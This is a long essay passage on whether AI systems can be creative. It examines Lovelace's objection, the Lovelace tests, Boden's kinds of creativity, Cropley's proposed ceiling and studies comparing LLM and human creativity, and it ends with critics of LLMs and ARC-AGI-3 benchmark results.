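Van Rooij and colleagues tried to show that machines can't learn to behave as people ordinarily do. An older doubt is that machines could never come up with anything themselves, even if they became very good at carrying out instructions.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it and in 1843 added long notes, in which she warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her main example was a calculation of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones. The operator would specify every step on punched cards. She allowed that someone could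 make up formulas at random and let the engine deduce results nobody would otherwise have thought of, but she expected little of use to come of it.

Turing thought Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe that machines could originate anything, but didn't prove that they couldn't. Given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, Babbage's Analytical Engine could imitate any other digital computer. So if even one digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too.

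Turing considered two variants of Lovelace's objection. The first is that machines never do anything really new, to which he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. The second is that machines never surprise us. Turing said they surprised him all the time, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

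The reply that machines can surprise us is weaker than it looks. If an engineer is surprised because he misjudged a voltage, his surprise doesn't show that the machine originated anything. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict its output for numbers they hadn't tried, but nobody would call the program creative.

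Turing's better argument was that people expect no surprises from machines because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A program can produce a result its author didn't know, even if she specified every step. Mathematicians also work out consequences when they derive a theorem from familiar axioms, and people still give them credit for the theorem.

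Lovelace's remark fits LLMs less well than it fits a program for computing Bernoulli numbers. Engineers specify the arithmetic and the training procedure, but none of them knows how to write down the steps that lead to a particular sonnet. Turing foresaw something like this when he proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. He also suggested a more useful question than whether machines can surprise us, which is whether a machine could respond to an idea with a whole theory. He thought a few minds do this, while most produce on average less than one idea for each idea they receive.

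### A test that depends on the examiner

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the objection into an examination. They complained that the Turing test encourages programmers to trick the judges. To pass the Lovelace test, a system has to meet these conditions:

- It produces something, such as a story.
- It does so by processes that it could repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
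- Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did it.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) traces the Lovelace Test to Searle's Chinese Room, since a machine that mindlessly follows a rulebook might pass Turing's test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the system could also, with enough time, explain what it produced. If the system had learned from examples, the designer could work out which ones were responsible.

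Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can record every multiplication that an LLM performs while writing a sonnet. If that record explains the sonnet, every program fails the test, and so would a person whose brain activity was recorded in the same detail. But perhaps an explanation has to be something a person can follow, such as a reason for choosing one image over another. Engineers can seldom give such a reason for an LLM's choices, so LLMs would pass easily, even with a dull sonnet. Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect from their system". This is true enough of programs with handwritten rules, but not of LLMs.

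The verdict on the same sonnet can also change. If somebody discovers next year how to read a network's weights, a system that passes today will fail. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately based the test on what the designer can explain, so it is a reasonable test of how well engineers understand their machines but a poor test of whether the machines are creative.

Riedl proposed a replacement test that does not depend on what the designer knows. A judge chooses a type of creative work and sets conditions it must meet. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to save the world with help from a talking cat. A referee rules out demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge keeps adding conditions until the system fails, and the system's score is the average number of rounds it passes across many judges.

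In 2014, Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass the test. LLMs can now easily write the story with the talking cat. He also described the test as resistant to Chinese Room arguments, which is only partly true. A machine that relies on stored stories would fail, because nobody could store one for every combination of conditions. But the test doesn't answer Searle, who was willing to grant that the machine's output is perfect. It also doesn't reward quality, since the work only has to be as good as an unskilled person's.

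### Combining, exploring and transforming

The standard definition of creativity requires a product to be new and effective. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, adds that it should also be surprising. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, compare these three requirements to patent law, which usually requires an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Boden also distinguishes between ideas that are new to the person who has them and those that are new in history. A child who works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided has been creative only in the first sense.

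Boden describes three kinds of creativity:

- **Combining** means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as the idea of a cyborg combines an organism with a machine. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, asked LLMs to find analogies between unrelated things. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 matched the barnacles on the whale's skin with the dust mites in the mattress cover. It then matched the vacuum cleaner with an invention of its own, a drone that grooms whales.
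- **Exploring** means finding new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. A composer who writes a new fugue is exploring. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an LLM that applies an existing style of verse to a mathematical theory, though it credits much of the surprise to the user who thought of asking.
- **Transforming** means changing the rules, so that people can think things that were previously inconceivable. Mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed other geometries.

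Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that AI agents built on LLMs can combine and explore, but not that they can transform. They borrow a distinction between three ways of going beyond examples. Suppose all the examples lie on a line. A system interpolates if it fills in the gaps between them, extrapolates if it continues further along the line, and "hyperpolates" if it works out what lies off the line. They think that transformation requires hyperpolation, and that LLMs can't do it because they choose likely continuations according to a model of human language. In their view, this limit also applies to agents that write new tools for themselves, because the same model writes the tools.

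Franceschelli and Musolesi apply this to GPT-5.2's recent discovery of a new formula in theoretical physics. The model simplified a series of expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a general rule. They classify this as extrapolation.

That seems a fair description of the formula, but the general argument is less convincing. An LLM also learns from books by people who overturned old ideas, and these include many examples of somebody dropping an assumption and following up the consequences. Whether it can do the same with an assumption that nobody has yet dropped is an open question. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from what they learned from people.

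The line between exploring and transforming also depends on how one describes the space. Non-Euclidean geometry transforms Euclid's geometry, but it also lies within the space of possible sets of axioms, and a program could reach it by changing Euclid's axioms one at a time. The hard part would be recognising which of the resulting geometries are worth studying, and this is again the problem of relevance.

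Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that nobody knows how to test for transformation systematically, and that such a test may be impossible. They would look for an AI that founds an artistic style or invents a new way of programming. Very few people do either, so a machine could do neither and still match a well-educated adult.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims to have calculated a limit that would affect all of an LLM's creative work. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the reasoning, which comes to this:

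1. A product's creativity is its effectiveness multiplied by its novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. An LLM chooses words by their probability, *p*. A probable word suits its context, so effectiveness rises with *p*. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" works well.
3. A probable word is also an expected one, so novelty falls as *p* rises. "Growling cloud" would be new, but it makes no sense. As a simplification, novelty is 1 minus effectiveness.
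4. Creativity is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)². A square is never negative, so the score can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is ½.
5. On a scale of human creativity that runs from private insights to works of genius, 0.25 marks the boundary between amateurs and professionals.

Cropley calls this a "fundamental upper limit" in the abstract of the preprint *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*. The algebra is correct, but the limit comes entirely from the third step. If novelty is always 1 minus effectiveness, their product can't exceed 0.25, whatever the two words mean and whoever is writing.

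Cropley's comparison uses one scale for people and another for machines. He gets a higher limit for people by letting their novelty and effectiveness vary independently. But an LLM can assign a probability to each word of *Hamlet* as easily as to each word of its own output, so by the formula, no word in *Hamlet* scores above 0.25 either. How an LLM chooses its words doesn't justify a separate scale, because the standard definition is about products, and a sentence is equally effective whether a person or a machine wrote it.

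The link between probability and effectiveness is also loose. "The cat sat on the evidence" is improbable but would work well in a detective story. A word is often improbable only because there are many good alternatives. If a thousand names would suit a character equally well, each has a probability of 0.001, and by the formula every one is almost completely ineffective. Probable words can fail too. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can assign high probability to its next words while getting the facts wrong.

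The trade-off between novelty and effectiveness is partly real. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared how improbable expressions were with whether readers judged them creative. Improbable expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but the vast majority of the highly improbable ones were not. Readers also judged some expressions creative that weren't improbable. So most departures from the expected fail, as Cropley says, but novelty doesn't strictly determine effectiveness.

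A whole work is also far less probable than any one word in it. If a poem has 100 words and each had a probability of ½, the probability of the whole poem is about 1 in 10³⁰. The poem is almost certainly new, even though none of its words was unlikely. Cropley's formula, applied to the whole poem, would give a score of almost zero, however good the poem was. Novelty can also lie in the plan. A detective story whose narrator turns out to be the murderer doesn't need any unusual words. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the same point about agents, which can reach a creative result through a series of standard steps.

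According to Dolan, the analysis assumes that the model always takes the most probable word or samples in a simple way. Developers have several other methods:

- **Changing the temperature.** Before sampling, a program can raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become ⅔ and ⅓, so the less likely word comes up more often. By itself this is no answer to Cropley, because anyone who accepts his formula can apply it to the new probabilities.
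- **Searching.** A system can produce many drafts and keep the best. If one draft in 1,000 is both original and good, then 10,000 independent drafts will almost certainly include at least one. The difficulty is then to recognise it. A program can do that for a proof, but it is much harder for a poem.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Rewards change the weights, so the model can come to give a high probability to something that people rarely write. The word is then likely for the model but still new to readers, and *p* no longer measures how expected it is. What happens in practice depends on the reward. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) mentions work arguing that training on human preferences has limited value for writing jokes.

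In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley says that LLMs can't reach professional standards "under current design principles", and that doing so would require an architecture whose ideas are not tied to past statistical patterns. This is a claim about method, and it is narrower than it sounds because developers were already using search and reinforcement learning when he published it. His argument may help explain why an LLM's first answer to a vague request is so often bland, but it doesn't establish a limit on what such systems can produce.

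### Does it matter who made it?

Cropley's argument and the argument about transformation are both about products, while other critics are concerned with the maker. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative also takes sentience on stricter philosophical definitions.

Some of these critics stress intention. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) summarises their view that AI may simulate creativity convincingly but has no creative intention and expresses no self. Franceschelli and Musolesi agree that present agents lack intention, since an agent runs through its program and cannot decline to produce an output. Working to order can't be the whole objection, because composers have written fine music that way. The more serious objection is that a machine doesn't mean anything by the music it produces.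 But Franceschelli and Musolesi note that shells and leaves can be new, valuable and surprising although nobody intended them. A product can therefore meet the definition without intention, even if a creator may need it.

Often the person using the machine does intend something. A user who asks for a poem about a theorem, rejects six versions and rewrites the ending has done some of the creating, but one who just types "write a poem" has done hardly any, so this reply applies better to some users than to others.

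Lived experience is harder to assess because it can affect both the maker and the work. Alesha Brown, who runs publishing and production companies, told Live Science in *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* that no LLM has childhood trauma or risks its relationships to make a film. She called this "an argument about agency and depth", not a mathematical proof. Cameron Shackell of Queensland University of Technology goes further, arguing that AI's lack of contact with the world limits what it can produce and its capacity for "eureka" moments.

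Writers can manage without direct experience. Stephen Crane was born after the American Civil War and wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* without having seen a battle. But he had presumably been frightened, whereas an LLM has only been trained on descriptions of fear. Readers can judge whether its war stories are worse as a result, even without knowing who wrote them. A memoir, however, is valued as testimony, so readers feel cheated if its author turns out to have invented everything, even though the text hasn't changed. A machine can't supply that value, however well it writes. The argument has little force for proofs or bridges, which nobody values as testimony.

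Another argument is that creativity depends on a community. Artists and scientists work within a tradition, and their peers decide which contributions to promote and preserve. Their peers' judgment matters most when a work breaks the accepted rules, because the old standards can't show whether it is a breakthrough or a mistake. Early listeners to atonal music had to decide whether the composer had abandoned traditional harmony on purpose or merely failed at it. It helped to know that he could write in the old style and give reasons for leaving it. People might refuse to take a machine that seriously, and then it would never change a tradition, whatever it produced.

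That would be a fact about the audience, and audiences change their minds. It would also be odd to say that a neglected painter became creative only when critics discovered her after her death. The community's approval seems to be evidence that a work is creative, or a condition of its having influence, rather than what makes it creative. Approval also depends more on trust in the maker in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof from an unknown author line by line, but there is no comparable way to check a new style of painting.

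Two of the shortcomings that Franceschelli and Musolesi find in the maker could also affect the work. Current agents have no interest of their own in a task, whereas people tend to be more creative when they enjoy a problem or have found it themselves. And what an agent learns during one task usually doesn't change the underlying model. A painter's tenth picture benefits from the previous nine, but an LLM with unchanged weights carries over only the notes that the system feeds back to it, if there are any. Researchers are working on both problems by rewarding curiosity and by developing networks that keep learning after their initial training. If these methods make the work more original, the critics were right that the maker lacked something, and engineers will have supplied some of it.

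## How does AI's creative work compare with people's?

People can compare LLMs' creative work with their own, whatever the models may lack as creators. Psychologists have given LLMs tests of creative thinking designed for people. Other researchers have given models practical problems to solve, or asked people to write stories with a model's help.

### Unrelated words and uses for a brick

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. A program scores the answer without a human judge:

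1. It looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word. Another program has worked these vectors out from a huge body of text, so that words with similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions.
2. For each pair of words, it calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It takes 100 × (1 − cosine) as the distance between the two words, and averages this over all the pairs.

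The test treats "shoes" and "soccer" as close in meaning, and "rosemary" and "prickle" as further apart. People's average score is between about 77 and 81, depending on the sample. Test-takers don't have to do anything with the words, so the test measures at most a precondition for combining ideas, the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

The older Alternative Uses Task comes closer to testing how well people combine ideas. It asks them to think of unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. Human judges, or programs trained to imitate them, rate each answer for originality, so using the brick as a paperweight scores higher than building a house with it.

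Early results favored GPT-4. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that it beat 96% of people at naming unrelated words, even when it always chose the most probable token. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* also found that GPT-4 outperformed people.

Larger studies have been less favourable to AI. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people on the word test. GPT-4 beat the human average, and at a high temperature its mean score of 85.6 was higher than 72% of people's scores. Among a wider range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative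 potential of human and machine creativity* also found people ahead at the top end, and models no better than people on average.

The comparison with the more creative half puts the models at a disadvantage, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues selected the better half of people by their scores on this same test but averaged all 500 of each model's lists, good and bad. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* avoids this problem by counting how often models reach a fixed human standard. It tested 14 LLMs in early 2025. On alternative uses, every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' responses reached the level of the top 10% of people. A model whose answers were as good and as varied as people's would reach that level about 10% of the time.

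Models seem to vary less in creativity than people do. Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, had models produce chains of 20 associated words and measured the distances between the words. People's scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, and models' from 0.69 to 0.83. The leading models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, and professional actors did better than both. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, found a similar pattern when the task was to think of alternative uses for objects. ChatGPT-4o's originality fell between that of the less creative and the more creative of 81 psychology students.

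Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the conditions under which people are tested. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an experiment in which chatbots had outdone people at thinking of alternative uses for objects. The researchers thought the original instructions and time limit had put people at a disadvantage, so they changed both in a second version. The chatbots still scored higher on average, but their best answers no longer scored significantly higher than people's best answers.

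Newer models have not always done better on these tests. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* found no improvement during the previous 18 to 24 months, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo did worse than the older GPT-4. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the word test to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion weights. Scores rose by about 1.5 points on average for each tenfold increase in size, but the gains shrank as the models grew. LLMs improved enormously at mathematics and programming over the same period, so either their creativity has lagged behind or these tests don't detect what has improved.

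### Random words beat the models

There is good reason to doubt the word test. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) wrote a program that draws nouns at random from a dictionary database. When they scored the test with newer word vectors, which rare words distort less, no model family scored higher than the random draws at any temperature.

The test could still be useful for people. A person trying to think of unrelated words keeps slipping into associations, and how well she resists them may reveal something about her imagination. People's scores also correlate with their results on other creativity tests. But a program can avoid associations without any imagination, so a program's high score means less. Even for people, the link between this kind of thinking and broader creativity is modest. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* cites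 a correlation of 0.27 from an analysis of many studies, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

The test doesn't measure effectiveness, the second half of the standard definition, so Nakajima and colleagues added a cue word. The ten words must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue, so random words now fail. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion".

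On this version, smaller and simpler models often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced ones stuck closer to the cue and varied less. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training make models' responses more appropriate but less novel. That may be right, but their measure of appropriateness is again the closeness of two vectors. A creative person might come up with a clever association that few people had ever made in print, and it would get a lower score.

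### AI teams against human teams

Tests with human judges can assess both whether an idea is new and whether it would work. In *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* (2025), Dolan reports on a meta-analysis of such tests by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, who pooled 115 results from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. The judges didn't know which ideas came from machines. AI had a small lead on average, but it was not statistically significant, and a few studies with very large effects accounted for much of it. GPT-4 had no reliable advantage either.

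De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that a model asked for a creative idea gives the "most likely creative idea", one that resembles what people have often called creative before. This plausibly explains a low-effort answer to a short request, but the model might still do better when someone makes it reject its first idea. And 17 experiments on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Claude can't establish what later models can do.

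Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, got a very different result. They recruited 462 people, who worked in 114 teams of three or six and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each problem. They also set up teams of three or six LLMs, which took turns to propose, criticise and revise ideas. There were six problems:

- Two were social: plastic waste and unequal education.
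- Two came from business: fragile supply chains and employees who leave.
- Two were deliberately odd, so that models were unlikely to have seen answers to them. In one, a new disease spreads when people say the word "sorry". In the other, researchers have discovered that singing in the shower for at least 20 minutes is good for your health.

Five trained judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source. Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score.

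| | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 341 | 4,541 |
| Average novelty | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Average usefulness | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Average creativity | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average creativity of the top 5% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Creativity of the best idea | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The AI teams produced about 13 times as many ideas, so their best idea is a poor basis for comparison. But the number of ideas doesn't explain the gap between the averages, or between the top 5% of each group. AI teams also produced all ten of the most creative ideas on each of the six problems, whereas in the earlier pattern the best people stayed ahead.

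Models working alone also scored well above the human teams, averaging between 0.25 and 0.31. Discussion helped GPT-4.1 a good deal but made little difference to o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

The AI ideas were mostly combinations. In one highly rated conversation about plastic waste, the models moved from financial incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. A conversation in which the models kept refining one idea scored poorly. Human teams tended to produce ideas that were either novel or useful, while AI teams more often produced ideas that were both. These ratings don't fit Cropley's formula, in which novelty falls by as much as effectiveness rises, though they use a different scale from his.

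Some features of the experiment may have favoured the AI teams:

- **Time and motivation.** The people were mostly students and young job-seekers who received £15 for about an hour. Twelve minutes is enough for a first idea, but people who solve such problems for a living take months. The LLM teams usually had 30 turns, and in some conditions 60.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in plain language so that style wouldn't reveal its source. Its instructions were to shorten long ideas and to leave brief ones at about their original length. If a human team submitted a single sentence, judges would have read a single sentence, which may look less thought out than a full paragraph.
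- **Judging on paper.** The judges agreed with each other fairly well, but they could assess only whether an idea sounded practical. Nobody tried to run a supply chain with it.

The mix of solutions, on the other hand, should have helped people's novelty ratings. Judges rated each solution's novelty relative to the others, more than nine in ten of which came from AI. If the AI solutions had all been alike, the human ones should have stood out.

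The experiment is strong evidence that LLMs can beat groups of ordinary people at thinking up solutions to a problem quickly. It is much weaker evidence about how LLMs compare with specialists, and no evidence about whether the solutions work. The models were far from the newest, since GPT-4.1 and o3 both date from 2025.

### Do the models all have the same ideas?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied what happens when many people take suggestions from the same LLM. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

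Stories by writers who could ask AI for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story seemed. The gains were largest for writers who had done poorly on the word test, which Doshi and Hauser gave everyone beforehand, and almost zero for those with high scores.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into a vector and compared it with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to AI raised the similarity by 0.7 to 0.9 points, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unassisted stories. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers as a whole get less variety.

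All the suggestions in that experiment came from one model, but later work suggests that the problem is general. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans for a smartphone and alternative uses for objects. For each task they calculated the average similarity of two human answers, κ(human), and of two answers by the same model, κ(AI), both on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the two with a ratio:

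ρ = (1 − κ(AI)) / (1 − κ(human))

For example, if pairs of human stories have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of AI stories 0.7, ρ is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A value of 1 would mean the model's answers were as varied as people's. All three models scored below 1 on all three tasks. The result also held when Azad and Baten compared the stories' plots, the slogans' wording and the underlying uses for each object.

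They also estimate how the cost to each writer grows as more people use the same model. Let Δ be the amount by which κ(AI) exceeds κ(human), X the number of other people using the model, and γ the value of being distinctive. The cost is then

γ(1 − e^(−XΔ)).

With Δ = 0.01, a writer loses about 10% of the value of being distinctive if there are ten other users, and almost all of it if there are 500. The calculation treats an extra 0.01 of similarity as a 1% chance that two works make each other redundant. This is a strong assumption, because two detective stories can have a lot in common and both be worth reading.

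The word test shows the same tendency. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. The words within each of GPT-4's lists could differ greatly even though the lists closely resembled each other.

Repetition across an LLM's answers doesn't obviously count against its creativity. Researchers usually compare many answers from one LLM with single answers from many people. A novelist who wrote a thousand opening paragraphs in an afternoon would repeat herself too, and we wouldn't conclude that she was less creative than the average person. A fairer comparison would be with many answers to the same question from one person, ideally someone who forgets each answer before giving the next, as the model does.

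But sameness matters if LLMs are to replace many writers or researchers, because a thousand copies of one model may contribute much less than a thousand people. Searching through thousands of drafts is also less promising if most are variations on the same few ideas.

Some of the sameness comes from how people use the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that a higher temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less and raised its score. Azad and Baten brought models closer to human variety by raising the temperature or by giving each request a different personality, drawn from 32 combinations of traits. However, Hu and colleagues found that assigning personalities made GPT-4.1's ideas more useful but less novel, and left their overall creativity about the same. So a model's answers can become more varied without each one becoming more novel.

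### Stories, pictures and people who know the field

Unlike the words in a list, the parts of a story have to belong together. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared haikus and film plot summaries written by models with ones written by people. They measured how far apart in meaning the words of each text were, taking account of context. People's texts scored significantly higher than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For short stories written by people, this measure agrees well with readers' judgments of creativity. But it has the same weakness as the word test, because a text can range widely in meaning without being good.

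Writing a haiku or a film plot mainly involves exploratory creativity, Boden's second kind, because the writer works within an existing form. Domanti and colleagues report that commercial LLMs have had trouble with conflict and humour, which tragedy and comedy depend on. A short test may miss this weakness, because an eight-sentence story can succeed with one good idea, while a play has to sustain conflict for two hours.

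Experts can't always tell AI's work from people's, though. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* cites studies in which AI-generated scientific abstracts and visual art fooled experts. Domanti and colleagues mention *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason M. Allen made with the image generator Midjourney. It won a fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen wrote the prompt, so the prize was partly for his own work. The US authorities refused him copyright because they couldn't separate his contribution from Midjourney's.

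Passing for an expert's work is also a lower standard than matching the best expert work. Scientific abstracts have a familiar structure, and a model can write a convincing one about an experiment that nobody carried out. If experts can't spot the fake, that shows the model can imitate the form of an abstract without showing that it has discovered anything.

### From ideas to discoveries

Besides thinking of ideas, scientists and artists have to find a problem worth working on, choose among their ideas, test them and revise them. The tests above supply the problem and seldom require carrying out a solution, so a system could excel at them and still be a poor scientist. A low score at naming unrelated words wouldn't show that a system is a bad scientist either, since a mathematician, for example, needs ideas that fit the problem more than ideas that are far apart.

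Mathematics and physics provide a different kind of evidence, because other people can check whether a result is correct rather than rely on five judges' ratings of its usefulness. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* cites several cases in which mathematicians used AI to help solve open problems, and GPT-5.2 proposed the new formula in physics that Franceschelli and Musolesi classify as extrapolation. Solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve is also a much higher standard than beating students in a 12-minute exercise.

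Such results are mostly examples of exploring, because mathematicians had already stated the problem and agreed on what would count as a solution. None of the tests in this section measures transforming, Boden's third kind of creativity. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theories that overturn a field may need different measures from theirs.

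## Are language models the wrong road to general intelligence?

Some of the best-known critics of LLMs think that AGI is possible and object only to the way most companies are trying to build it. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet all hold this view, but for different reasons, so a result that refutes one critic's argument may not affect the others.

### Generalising, planning and learning

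Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that neural networks often fail on anything unlike their training examples. R&D World (2026) reports that he first wrote about this in 1998 and regards it as a structural fault. He also thinks LLMs lack a stable world model, an internal record of what exists and how it changes. A chess player without one would lose track of the pieces and try illegal moves. Marcus prefers hybrid systems, in which separate modules do different jobs and some use explicit symbols. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts the structures of molecules.

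He also denies that "scaling", or using more data and computing power, will necessarily keep making models cleverer. He compares it to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then ended. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has praised Marcus's case against LLMs. This was surprising because Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods with enough computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. That argument also weighs against Marcus's remedy if its modules depend on people working out in advance how the mind divides its tasks.

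LeCun thinks that text says too little about the physical world, and that predicting words is not planning. He wants machines to learn, largely from video, what their actions will lead to, and then to choose the action with the best predicted result. In talks since 2023 he has also argued that long answers from an LLM are bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of being a mistake that ruins the answer, and that mistakes are independent. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability

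(1 − e)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer is right less than 1% of the time.

The algebra is correct, but a wrong token need not ruin an answer, because LLMs trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back. The value of *e* is not fixed either. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In LeCun's formula, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 0.69/*e* steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a person needs, the roughly 200-fold increase from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 implies that *e* fell to about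 1/200 of its earlier value.

METR's figures are rough. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% to correct an error, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. If errors did occur at a steady rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

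Chollet's objection rests on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. Developers can get a system to do almost anything well with enough practice, but by that definition a system that needed a million games to learn chess has not shown much intelligence by playing it. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* cites a podcast interview in which Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, because money went to LLMs instead of other ideas.

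Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. However, respondents could have taken "current AI approaches" to mean either bigger LLMs or everything that developers were then adding to them.

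### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. A task in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every enclosed space with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Rules differ from task to task, so memorised answers are little use. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December.

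ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games. The player sees a grid and can take actions, but isn't told the rules or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what they do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game. The score also depends on how few actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

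In the summer of 2026, LLMs still looked bad at this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, then scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Among other things, the harness controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, when Sol's low score puzzled it. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

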